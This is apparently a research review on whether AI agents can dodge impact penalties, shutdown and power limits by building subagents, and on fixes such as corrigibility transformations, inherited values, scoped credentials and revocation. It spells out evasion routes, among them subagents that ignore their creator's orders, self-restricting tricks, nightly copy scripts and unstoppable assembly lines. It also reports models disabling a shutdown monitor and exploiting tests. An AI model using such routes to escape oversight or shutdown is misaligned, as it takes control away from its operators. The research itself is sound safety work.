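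Rollouts help only partly. If the rollouts use a policy other than doing nothing, the agent can build the subagent to preserve the agent's abilities as long as the agent follows that policy, and to act freely once the agent deviates from it. If the agent does nothing in the rollouts, the subagent can't tell the imagined future from the real one, in which the agent also does nothing. The penalty then works like the inaction baseline from the moment the subagent is finished, so the subagent has to follow the weaker rule about its actions.

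In the discussion under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another post in the series, a reader argued that designers could choose auxiliary goals that any active subagent would achieve, such as one that rewards every state except the one just before the subagent was built. In a rollout, the subagent would change something, so the agent would be penalized for building it. Armstrong replied that this penalty must be larger than the penalty for other useful plans, and that an intelligent subagent can control its effects on the auxiliary goals more finely than most actions can. A designer who wants any work done must set the penalty low enough to allow some actions, and building a subagent may be among the least penalized of them.

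This seems the weakest part of Armstrong's case. The examples are worked out by hand on small grids with one auxiliary goal. A real penalty might use thirty, and a half-built subagent could disturb any of them. Building the subagent also uses up materials and time. Armstrong concedes that many constraints would apply at once, but argues that a more capable agent would have many more actions to choose from. No one has proved that an agent can always build a subagent without incurring a penalty, or that a well-chosen set of auxiliary goals would stop it.

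### Gaining, losing and holding an ability

Under the inaction baseline, the result depends on which changes the designer penalises. The key fact is that two agents working together can do at least as well as one of them relying on the other's fixed program. Let $v_R(s;\pi_A,\pi_S)$ be the value of goal $R$ when the agent follows policy $\pi_A$ and the subagent follows $\pi_S$, and let $\sigma(\pi_A)$ be what the subagent's program makes it do in response to $\pi_A$. Then

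$$\max_{\pi_A,\,\pi_S} v_R(s;\pi_A,\pi_S) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi_A} v_R(s;\pi_A,\sigma(\pi_A)) = V^A_R(s)$$

The left side is what the pair could achieve, and the right side is what the penalty measures.

A rule that the agent must preserve an ability still works when the agent builds a subagent. If the agent alone is above the required level, the agent and subagent together must be above it too. Suppose the red button is 15 steps away, for an attainable utility of 0.21, and the agent has to give its own legs to the subagent. It can no longer reach the button, so its attainable utility falls to zero and it is penalized. Sending the subagent to press the button doesn't help for long, because the button gives a reward only once and the ability is gone afterwards. The agent can avoid the penalty only by building a subagent that obeys it, and then it has kept the ability in a useful sense.

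A rule against gaining an ability fails because limiting the agent's own measured ability doesn't limit what the agent and its subagent can do together. The agent's measured ability can stay at 0.43 even when the two together could press the red button on the next move.

The original AUP penalty counts both increases and decreases in the agent's attainable utility. The agent is penalized for becoming weaker, but it and a subagent can together become stronger without penalty. Armstrong describes a case in which only the subagent can move. It stays within eight steps of the red button and takes exactly eight turns to reach it when ordered to. This satisfies both halves of the rule because the agent's attainable utility is always 0.43, however fast the subagent could move. Similarly, someone whose pocket money is supposed to stay constant could spend any extra cash but keep a bank card.

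| What the designer penalises | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline, no rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Losing an ability | Still works | Fails |
| Gaining an ability | Mostly fails | Fails |
| Any change in an ability | Stops losses but mostly not gains | Fails |
| Changes in the world, whoever makes them | Still works | Fails |

For safety, it would be better if these results were reversed, because the main worry about a capable agent is that it will gain too much power. Relative reachability, the measure from Krakovna and colleagues described earlier, still works under the inaction baseline because it penalises only losses, but it was not designed to stop an agent from gaining power.

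The last row of the table covers penalties that don't refer to any particular agent. Armstrong had earlier proposed one called *twenty billion questions*, which tracks the expected values of a huge number of facts about the world. A subagent that changes one of these facts triggers the penalty just as its creator would. But such a penalty doesn't apply to power until somebody uses it. Armstrong says the earlier measures worked only in narrow circumstances and needed tricks to get anything useful out of the agent.

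### Giving up control

Whatever an agent can order a subagent to do counts as the agent's own ability, so the agent has to give up some power to escape a limit on it. The most useful subagent for this shares the agent's goal but ignores its orders. In the earlier hub example, such a subagent raised its creator's expected reward without raising the creator's empowerment.

An agent can't correct a subagent that takes no orders, even if the subagent's program contains a mistake. An agent that isn't sure it can pass on its goal accurately has good reason to keep control. The loophole is therefore most attractive to an agent that can predict exactly what its subagent will do.

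More generally, Armstrong argues that the agent doesn't need a subagent. The penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own later actions. In the gridworld, it could block its own ability to turn while walking. It could then walk straight past the red button without being able to step on it, and reach the blue button in nine steps with no penalty for gaining power. A penalty on losses would catch this particular trick, because the agent's attainable utility for the red button would fall from 0.43 to zero. But Armstrong also describes an agent that builds a machine around itself, designed to obey the agent in situations that will never arise. The machine's own impact penalty is weaker and doesn't prevent it from gaining a lot of power. The agent formally keeps its abilities, but the machine is in effect the same agent with fewer limits.

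An agent can also get around such limits with ordinary software. Suppose an operator limits an agent by checking which machines it can log in to. The agent could install a program that copies data from a restricted machine every night, then delete its own password for that machine. The check would show that the agent could log in to fewer machines, but the program would keep copying the data.

### Why not count the subagent's power too?

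A natural fix is to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty, though the designer would have to specify in advance what counts as a subagent. When the subagent stands beside the red button, its attainable utility is 0.90, so including that value would make the penalty large.

Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a boulder. The subagent in the gridworld needs no intelligence because it only has to travel in a straight line, so the agent might get the same result by rolling a boulder down the corridor. Calculating what the boulder could do would require imagining it deciding to go south, which makes no sense. But a robot with a fixed program can't go south either. Its code determines its path just as momentum determines the boulder's, and both follow from the laws of physics. A definition that covers the robot but not the boulder needs a principled difference between them.

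One possible way to identify a subagent is by how much information it uses. In an earlier sketch, Armstrong imagined a paperclip hidden behind one of a hundred doors, and an agent that has to sleep before a voice announces which one. If the agent programs a robot to open a random door, it has a 1% chance of getting the paperclip. If the robot listens to the announcement first, the chance is 100%, and the robot seems more like an agent. But the measure fails when a guard blocks the way. A robot that talks its way past the guard has to process much more information than one that kills the guard with a bomb, yet the second is hardly less dangerous. Armstrong expected the approach to fail without some further idea. A capable agent could also exploit any imperfect definition by building a subagent that falls just outside it.

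A limit on an agent's power could avoid the need to define a subagent by counting the abilities of everything in the environment, but it would then count people's abilities too. A reader of Armstrong's summary pointed out that this would give the agent a reason to stop people from getting better at the auxiliary goals. The same reader compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends on the son's age and many other details, and suspected that a robust penalty would need similar details. Turner disagreed, arguing that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was the wrong thing to look for.

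*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent an explicit action for creating a subagent. Every subagent created this way inherits its creator's ranked list of five values, which starts with deference to people and ends with the task itself. The fourth value is a version of attainable utility preservation (AUP), a penalty based on comparing auxiliary features of the world, such as whether the off switch works, before and after each action. In this framework, the safety of subagents comes mainly from the inheritance rule rather than the penalty.

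This is a reasonable model of a harness with a spawn command, where the operator can see each new subagent and control what it starts with. It doesn't cover an agent that schedules a script or leaves instructions where other agents will find them. The OpenAI agents that used a message board in July 2026 could hand out work without creating subagents.

### Turner's reply

Turner answered in February 2020, three days after Armstrong's illustrated summary appeared. The subagent trick works because the agent pursues one goal while the penalty measures its ability to achieve another. In the gridworld, the agent can keep its ability to reach the red button constant while it gets much better at reaching the blue one. Turner's solution is to penalise the agent for becoming better at achieving its own goal. The agent seeks power to achieve that goal, so penalising every increase in its ability to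 do so should remove its reason to seek power. A subagent that kept this ability low to avoid the penalty would defeat the purpose of building it.

After several other changes, the new reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s')] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'')],\; 0\right)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $s'$ is the state after action $a$, and $s''$ is the state after doing nothing. The numerator leaves out the reward the agent collects immediately, so the agent can do useful work without being penalized. It also ignores losses, because a mild agent will often pass up chances to do better. The denominator is what the agent loses by pausing for one step. Dividing by it keeps the penalty from becoming negligible when an agent is already so powerful that no single action changes its prospects much.

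In the gridworld, the blue button now determines the penalty. Suppose the subagent needs five more turns of building and will then take five turns to reach the button. If the agent continues building this turn, the button will be nine turns away, which is worth 0.39. If it pauses, the button will be ten turns away, worth 0.35. Building therefore raises the agent's ability to achieve its own goal by 0.04 compared with doing nothing, so the agent incurs a penalty and the original trick no longer works.

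Armstrong described another evasion, which Turner credits to Ofer, another participant in the debate. The agent programs the subagent to waste a turn if it is finished on time, and to start at once if it is finished a turn late. The button will then be ten turns away whether the agent continues or pauses, so the numerator is zero. Once the subagent is finished, the agent does nothing forever, which also incurs no penalty, and the subagent can pursue the goal without restriction. The evasion loses one turn. It works only if building the subagent is close to the best plan but not the best. If it were the best, pausing would be equally good, and Turner's rule has the agent do nothing whenever that is optimal.

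The reply therefore closes the loophole between two different goals but leaves the one in the baseline. Turner largely agreed, both with this and with Armstrong's view that the underlying problem is an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions. But Turner doubted that the problem was insurmountable, because earlier objections to AUP had often been fixable. This one had survived several improvements, which Turner took as some evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder to fix.

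The new version did better in one small test, a grid where the agent can disable its off switch. The original disabled the switch and finished its task whenever $\lambda$ was 1 or less. The new one did so only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less, so a designer has more room for error in setting the penalty.

Other researchers doubted that this would carry over to harder tasks. An agent told to put a strawberry on a plate might do so without taking over the world, take over the world in the process, or do nothing. A good penalty should produce the first result, but critics suspected that as $\lambda$ increased, the new version would switch the agent straight from taking over the world to doing nothing. The new version also loses one of the original method's main advantages, because an agent penalized only for becoming better at its own goal has no reason to avoid breaking a vase that is irrelevant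 to that goal.

In his dissertation two years later, Turner presented AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and acknowledged that he had no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

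## Whether a shutdown order reaches the subagents

If designers cannot reliably stop an agent from building subagents, they might still be able to make sure that everything it builds stops on command. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) includes this requirement in its definition of a correctable agent. It also shows that a well-known way of making an agent accept shutdown gives the agent no reason to build subagents that also accept shutdown. Most later proposals either assume that somebody can recognise when an agent creates a subagent or leave the problem open.

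### The requirement

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it. A corrigible agent lets its programmers change it or switch it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it changes itself or creates new systems, so any agents it creates must also be corrigible.

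The paper "Corrigibility" considers an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, and should have no reason to prevent or cause the press. It should build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

The subagent requirement is hard to state exactly. An agent that preserved its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. It is also unclear what shutdown means for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Halting all the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the work safely might keep parts of the agent running for days.

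### Why an indifferent agent builds things that keep running

*Utility indifference*, a technique that Armstrong proposed, removes an agent's usual reason to resist shutdown by compensating it for whatever it loses when somebody presses the button. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent maximises

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

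$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a]$$

Here $U_N$ measures success at the normal goal, $U_S$ measures how well the agent shuts down, and $a$ is what the agent does beforehand. The compensation $f(a)$ makes the agent's expected score the same in both cases.

Suppose the agent is writing software to control the machinery on a building site. The project is worth 100 if nobody presses the button, and making the machines obey a stop command lowers that by 1. If somebody presses the button, the project scores 0 if the machines halt safely and −1,000 if they keep going. With the stop command, the compensation is 99 − 0 = 99, so the agent expects 99 whether or not the button is pressed. Without it, the compensation is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, so the agent expects 100 either way and leaves the stop command out. Soares and colleagues prove that it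 would do so however little the command lowered the project's value and however much harm the machines could do.

An agent without compensation would make a better choice here. With a 10% chance of a button press, it would expect 0.9 × 99 = 89.1 points with the stop command and 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 points without it, so it would include the command. But it would also lose 99 points whenever somebody pressed the button, which would give it a strong reason to prevent the press. Compensation removes that reason, but it also removes any reason to care what the machines do afterwards.

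The same compensation can lead an agent to build a device that presses the agent's own button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent then expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed, so it builds the arm. Armstrong's own version of the technique would not make the agent neglect the stop command, but it still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, for instance by taking bad gambles.

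Soares and colleagues also considered penalising an agent for creating other agents without shutdown buttons. They rejected this because the agent would still have an incentive to create them and would look for ways around the penalty's wording. The boulder in Armstrong's gridworld shows how easily a useful device could fall outside a definition of "subagent".

### Two assembly lines at the same price

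In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tested several kinds of compensation in a simulated car factory. In each time step, an agent with perfect foresight can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car is always worth 1. By default, people press the button after six steps, but the agent can build one fewer petrol car and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later date. Without compensation, the agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect.

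When people press the shutdown button, Holtman's compensation gives the agent the reward it would have received without the press, minus the reward it can still get. A fully compensated agent did not lobby at all.

The agent can also use one step to build a second assembly line, which makes only petrol cars and has a subagent in charge. One version of the subagent stops when the main agent signals it, while the other keeps making petrol cars whatever happens. Both versions take the same resources to build.

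| Design of the main agent | Subagent it builds | Lobbying | When it sends the stop signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Stoppable | For delay | Just before the button press |
| Full compensation | Either | None | After the press, if the subagent can stop |
| Full compensation, plus a penalty for poor prospects after the press | Stoppable | None | After the press |
| 90% compensation | Stoppable | A little, for delay | After the press |

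After the button press, an unstoppable line loses 20 points per step. An agent that receives no compensation would bear that loss, so it avoids building such a line. Full compensation cancels the loss, so an agent that receives it has no preference between the two subagents.

The third design deducts 10,000 points for any state from which an agent with the post-button goal could earn less than 5 points in total. With an unstoppable line, such an agent would earn 10 points per step from electric cars but lose 20 per step from petrol cars, so its total would be far below 5. With a stoppable line, it would lose 20 points once, because the signal takes a step to arrive, and then earn 10 per step. The penalty is the same whenever people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby them.

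With 90% compensation, the agent's total after the press is

$$0.9\,V_N + 0.1\,V_S$$

where $V_N$ is what it would have earned without the press and $V_S$ is what it can earn afterwards. The remaining tenth of $V_S$ is enough to decide between two subagents that cost the same. But the agent still loses a tenth of the difference between $V_N$ and $V_S$ when people press the button, so it lobbies a little. It would also leave out the stop function if this saved enough money.

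None of the four designs works if the second line makes only petrol engines. The post-button goal counts finished cars, so engines that pile up in a warehouse don't lower the agent's score, and it has no reason to make that subagent stoppable. Penalising the agent for every unstoppable subagent would again require defining what counts as one. Holtman imagines a hobby club, started and subsidised by the agent, whose members enjoy building petrol engines for its cars. When people press the button, the agent should probably end the subsidy, but it is less clear that it should disband the club. Holtman suggests that something like property rights could mark which processes the agent is responsible for stopping. Society could also make sure that components with a built-in stop function are cheaper than those without.

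Holtman says the design meets all five requirements, but for subagents this relies on an assumption. Holtman expects advanced agents to want control over their subagents anyway, because they won't know which tasks they will need done later. This seems plausible for many tasks, but an agent could keep control of its subagents without letting its operators stop them. An agent trying to get around a limit on its own power may also gain by giving up control, as the one in Armstrong's gridworld did.

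### A limit on combined power

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) adds automatic limits. The agent stops if somebody presses a button, if it has run too long, or if the total reward it expects rises above a maximum. Holtman treats this expected total as a measure of the agent's power. The agent plans using a model of the world in which none of these limits exist, so it has no direct reason to disable them.

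The limit on power covers the agent and its subagents together, because the expected total includes whatever the subagents will contribute. Suppose the maximum is 1,000, and the agent expects to achieve 600 alone or 1,500 with a subagent. Once it plans to build the subagent, its expected total exceeds the maximum, and the limit stops it before it finishes building. But suppose it expects a total of only 900 with the subagent, and the subagent turns out to be much more capable. The total passes 1,000 when the subagent is already running, so the limit stops the main agent but not the subagent.

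The subagent probably doesn't have the agent's limits. The agent plans with a model in which limits never stop anything, so it has no reason to disable its own, and giving them to a subagent would look like wasted effort. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping subagents in an emergency as unsolved.

### Passing corrigibility on

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to change an agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates, including shutdown. Every action comes in two versions, one that accepts updates and one that refuses them without penalty. The agent estimates how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused updates. Its reward is this estimate, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. It receives the reward as soon as it chooses an action, and later rewards don't matter to it.

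Suppose a robot can go straight to its target, through a square where it may receive a shutdown signal, or take a detour to switch the signal off. If it refuses updates, the straight route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.8. With a bonus of 0.01 for accepting updates, going straight and accepting them earns 0.91, the highest available reward. The detour only wastes time, because the agent evaluates both routes as if it could refuse shutdown without penalty.

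This doesn't yet cover subagents. An incorrigible subagent could serve the original goal better than one that people might shut down, so the agent could still prefer to build it. Hudson therefore gives the agent a free option to refuse updates on behalf of all its subagents, and their subagents in turn. When it evaluates a corrigible subagent, it does so as if nobody would ever correct it. A penalty then rules out incorrigible ones:

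$$R_{RC}(s,a_i) = Q_G(s,a_0) - \delta_P\,\mathbf{1}[a \in \mathcal{A}_{NRC}] + \delta\,\mathbf{1}[i=1]$$

$Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the action's value to the original goal if the agent refuses updates, and $\delta$ is the bonus for accepting them ($i=1$). $\mathcal{A}_{NRC}$ is the set of actions that create an agent without this property. The penalty $\delta_P$ is larger than the difference in value between the best and worst actions. If actions are worth between 0 and 1 and the penalty is 1.1, creating an incorrigible subagent earns at most −0.1 before the bonus, while every other action earns at least 0.

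Hudson proves that an agent with this goal is corrigible and has no incentive to create incorrigible subagents, or subagents that would create incorrigible ones. Until somebody requests an update, the agent does as well as one that pursued the original goal with the penalty included. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include preserving itself, and that blocking updates by other means leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

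The most demanding assumption is that somebody knows which actions belong in $\mathcal{A}_{NRC}$. Hudson doesn't try to define the set fully, but suggests that, in the short term, it could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. But today's orchestrators rarely train their subagents. Instead, they write a prompt, and the harness runs the subagent from it.

Hudson's results suggest that a prompt can greatly change a model's behavior. Three language models received programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and learned that a monitor would shut them down if it detected them planning to do so. When told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, although they still exploited the tests in about 92% of cases. If a few lines of text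 can make this much difference, writing a subagent's instructions should probably count as creating an agent with a goal. None of the three main experiments involved subagents, however.

### Subagents that inherit their values

In Nayebi's framework, described earlier, subagents inherit their creator's five ranked values, which include keeping the off switch working and telling the truth. Nayebi proves that an assistant with these values is corrigible in a single decision, then extends the proof to a game with many rounds. In each round, the assistant can propose an action and wait for approval, act without asking, or switch itself off. The game's state includes a list of all active subagents.

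A failure means that the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or does something with too great an impact. Over $T$ rounds, the probability of at least one failure is at most

$$\varepsilon\, C \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{-t}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ combines the errors in learning the values and in planning, and $C$ is smaller when the weights on the five values are further apart. The proof requires a discount factor $\gamma$ below one third unless the designer also caps the rewards. The sum grows quickly with the number of rounds. With $\gamma = 0.3$, it is about 15 for three rounds and 73,000 for ten. The true risk may be far lower than this bound, but on a long task the bound guarantees very little unless the errors are tiny.

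Deference also slows work more when an agent has many subagents. An assistant that follows these values waits for a person to approve every action, including the creation of each new subagent, and its subagents do the same. Moonshot AI's largest swarms can take 4,000 steps, and having a person approve each one would use up most of the time the swarm saved.

Nayebi gets corrigible subagents by defining the spawn action so that it copies the parent agent's values exactly, and does not show that an agent would choose to pass them on. If an attacker later changes a subagent's values, no general method can decide for every such agent whether it will ever misbehave. Suppose an agent runs some computer program and does harm only if the program finishes. A method that always gave the right answer could be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which is the halting problem and has no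 general solution. Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so an operator could check a suspicious subagent's next thousand steps but would learn nothing certain about the ones after that.

### Agents that don't mind when they stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible course of events, and its length is the time until the agent shuts down. The post *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes the aim as making agents neutral about when they get shut down. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent trained this way maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is.

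Suppose an agent is equally likely to shut down after one hour, with 10 coins, or after five hours, with 50. It could spend one coin to cut the chance of early shutdown from 50% to 10%. An ordinary agent would pay, because its average would rise from 30 coins to 45. A POST agent compares 9 coins with 10 in the one-hour case and 49 with 50 in the five-hour case. It doesn't pay, because paying would leave it worse off in both cases.

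Now suppose the agent can start a subagent that keeps collecting coins after the agent shuts down, which adds 20 coins in either case. The agent would end up with 30 coins instead of 10, or 70 instead of 50, so it starts the subagent. POST alone doesn't guarantee that the agent won't do this, a point conceded in a reply in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

The reply is somewhat reassuring because an agent can copy itself perfectly just by copying its parameters, and the copy will also be neutral about shutdown. To make an equally capable subagent that resists shutdown, the agent would probably have to train one, and would have trouble getting it to pursue the right goal, a problem the legal scholar Peter Salib has written about. Developers could watch for this kind of training more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown. A POST agent also wouldn't use resources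 to make its own shutdown less likely, so it has no reason to use any to hide its subagents.

This seems a good answer for subagents that are copies. It is less convincing for an orchestrator that can choose among several models or do the same work with a simple nightly script. Even a neutral copy is only expected not to resist a shutdown order. Somebody still has to send the order, so a copy on a forgotten server could go on collecting coins for months.

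Hudson objects that a POST agent ignores how likely each trajectory length is, so it can weigh a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a shutdown order as if survival were guaranteed.

### A narrower problem

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that much of this sets a stricter standard than the case for existential risk requires. That case concerns catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. It would be enough if an agent shut down on request, and didn't block such requests, whenever its actions would otherwise lead to such a catastrophe. The evidence that current models sometimes resist shutdown comes from much less serious situations.

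An agent may prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, just as Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares at all about human preferences has a reason to comply. Showing that agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe requires assuming that they are badly mistaken about what people want, or mostly don't care.

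The distinction matters because making agents neutral about shutdown can make them less useful. Thorstad gives the example of a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. Agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to be neutral would choose between the two lengths at random, even if the longer game offered far more coins.

Thorstad explicitly sets aside the requirement to preserve shutdown as a system evolves, so the narrower problem leaves out subagents. The argument about the dog also depends on the dog hearing the command. If people warn only the orchestrator, it may heed the warning and stop while fifty subagents that never received it carry on. The catastrophe might also come from many subagents each doing a small, apparently harmless part. None of them would have a clear reason to think the warning was about its own actions.

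### Permissions, records and revocation

Operators can avoid some of these difficulties by controlling the resources a subagent needs for any goal, such as computing time, tokens and passwords.

Ordinary software has the same gap as Holtman's power limit. On Linux, when a program stops, the programs it started usually keep running. An administrator can put a program in a control group, and every program it starts joins the group automatically. The administrator can then stop the whole group at once and limit how many processes it contains. This works well for subagents on one machine, but it can't stop a subagent on another company's servers.

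A subagent that works elsewhere usually needs credentials, and these should grant less access at every step of delegation. If an orchestrator may change a repository until six o'clock, it might let a subagent read one folder until five. Google researchers described a suitable access token, the *macaroon*, in 2014. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions before passing it on, but can't remove the existing ones.

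Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user with a token instead of the user's password. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024 to connect models to tools, added OAuth in 2025 for servers that restrict access. Token Exchange, an OAuth extension from 2020, lets a program trade its token for another, which can have narrower permissions and list all the programs that have acted for the user. But under the extension, a service deciding whether to grant access considers only the program acting now and treats the earlier ones as background information. Cancelling the original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, because that depends on the implementation. An operator who revokes an orchestrator's access therefore can't assume that its subagents have lost theirs.

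Operators can also cap the number of subagents. Moonshot AI's cap is 300. A cap on each agent is much weaker than a cap on the whole run. If every agent may start 15 others, three levels of delegation can produce 15 + 225 + 3,375 = 3,615 subagents. Alternatively, operators can deduct each subagent's token budget from its creator's, so that a run given two million tokens can't use more than that, however many agents share them.

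An operator needs a record of which agent started which to stop a whole group of agents. The operator should first block new subagents and then stop orchestrators before the agents below them, because an orchestrator such as Kimi K2.6 reassigns the work of any subagent that fails. The record covers only subagents that the harness started, so it has no entry for a task that an agent posts on a message board, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

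If access expires by default, an operator can cut it off without a complete record of the subagents. In one version of Holtman's stop button, an operations centre regularly sends the agent a signed message that allows it to continue, and the agent treats a missing message as a button press. Short-lived credentials work similarly for subagents. If a token lasts ten minutes and the operator refuses to renew it, the subagent loses that access within ten minutes, even if nobody knows where the subagent is running. It can still use any data it has already copied and any passwords it obtained some other way.

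## Whether an agent can trust the agents it creates

An agent that delegates keeps its capacity to achieve a goal only if its subagent pursues that goal too. In Armstrong's gridworld, the robot could safely give up control of its subagent to escape a penalty because it had written the subagent's program and could predict every move. A language model that writes a paragraph of instructions for another language model is much less able to predict what the other model will do.

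### A principal-agent problem

Economists study the same difficulty between people. In a *principal-agent problem*, a principal, such as an employer, gives work to an agent who knows things the principal doesn't and may have different aims. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this to AI systems, with the orchestrator as principal. The orchestrator can't tell in advance what a subagent is like, because nobody can reliably read a model's aims from its parameters. It also can't easily see what the subagent does, because most of that happens in another context window. The paper calls the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it gets *agency loss*.

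A principal can sometimes reduce the loss by changing the agent's incentives. For example, a mine owner can't see whether a miner works hard. Each find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger one from one in three to two in three. The miner shirks on a fixed wage, and the owner expects $1,000. With a $100 bonus for the larger find, the miner works hard and the owner expects about $1,433. An orchestrator has no bonus to offer a running subagent, so it can only choose the subagent carefully, instruct it clearly and check its work.

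Agency loss can occur without conflicting aims. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search systems, describes an orchestrator that told a second model to get growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated visitors, the second model didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept repeating the request. Orchestrators also trusted research less when another model had done it, even when their instructions described that model as a specialist in factual questions.

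Small losses add up when agents delegate in sequence. If each handover keeps the goal intact with probability 0.95, and nobody restores a goal once it is lost, the probability that it survives $n$ handovers is

$$P(n) = 0.95^n, \qquad P(10) \approx 0.60$$

For the goal to have a 90% chance of staying intact through ten handovers, each handover would have to succeed about 99% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula with a loss of 3% per handover, which comes to a total loss of 14% after five handovers and 26% after ten. In the earlier example of an agent at the end of its budget, handing over was worthwhile only if the work would succeed at least 85% of the time. With a 5% loss per handover, three handovers in a row would meet that threshold but four would not, even if the extra handovers took no time.

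A wide group of subagents is less fragile than a long chain, in which every agent after a mistake starts from that mistake. An orchestrator with 300 subagents, each one handover away, should expect about 15 to pursue the wrong goal, but the other 285 are unaffected and their results may expose the mistakes.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent might avoid these losses by creating only successors that it can prove are safe. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that this is hard even when the successor has the same goal and reasons in the same way. According to *Tiling Agents*, the research area got its name because an agent that creates a similar agent, which creates another, repeats itself like a tile.

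Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory $T$, a set of axioms and rules of proof that includes arithmetic. It takes an action $b$ only if it can prove in $T$ that $b$ achieves its goal $G$. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't list everything the successor will do, and delegation would save little work if it had to. But it knows that the successor will have a proof for whatever it does. To approve the successor, it therefore needs to show that such proofs can be relied on:

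$$T \vdash \Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G) \quad \text{for every action } b$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves", and $\Box P$ means that $T$ proves $P$. The line means that $T$ proves, for every action, that if there is a proof in $T$ that the action achieves the goal, then it does.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. If $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$ for some statement $P$, then $T$ also proves $P$. An agent that could prove the line above for every action could therefore prove that every action achieves the goal, including the disastrous ones, and its proofs would be useless for choosing what to do. A sound theory can't prove in general that its own theorems are true, so the agent can't approve a successor that relies on proofs in that theory.

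The agent could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. If we add to $T$ an axiom saying that whatever $T$ proves is true, an agent that uses the larger theory can trust one that uses $T$. But each successor has one fewer such axiom than the agent that approved it, so an agent that starts with ten can be followed by ten generations of successors, and the last can't approve another.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe ways to extend the line of successors. One uses an endless sequence of theories, each of which justifies trust in the next, but it depends on a rather artificial logical trick. Another leaves the number of remaining additions unknown, so that the agent and its successor can share one theory. Neither naturally explains why an agent should trust its own reasoning.

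Agents that act on probabilities avoid the strict version of the problem because they only need to expect a successor to do well. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a tiling researcher reports losing interest in the Löbian approach because results based on probability seem strong enough. Those results still rely on substantial assumptions, including that an agent's future self will always choose the best action. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note, relaxes that assumption. If the future self's choices fall short of the best by at most one point, no self-modification can look more than one point better than staying unchanged. The error does not grow, but it remains a permanent obstacle unless it shrinks as the agent learns.

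Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Practical systems use tests instead. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code and keep versions that score well on software tasks. They found that an agent's score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, so they judged each agent by its descendants. An agent could therefore test its immediate successor thoroughly and still know little about the one after that.

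### Salib's argument

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that a capable AI would hesitate to build a more capable one for the same reasons that people should. Salib accepts Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses and assumes that alignment, or getting an AI to pursue the goals its maker intends, is hard. If so, a more capable AI is dangerous to its maker, whether the maker is a person or a machine.

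Suppose an AI that makes paperclips builds a successor that is better at making them. If each gets credit only for its own paperclips, they compete for the same metal and the successor wins. To avoid this, the first AI could connect both to a single reward signal. But training on a signal doesn't guarantee that a system will value what the signal measures. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal, because bending earned rewards. Its successor may discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting. The successor then makes more paperclips but fails by the first AI's values. To pass on its real goals, the first AI would have to find them among its billions of parameters, which is much the same problem that people face with AI.

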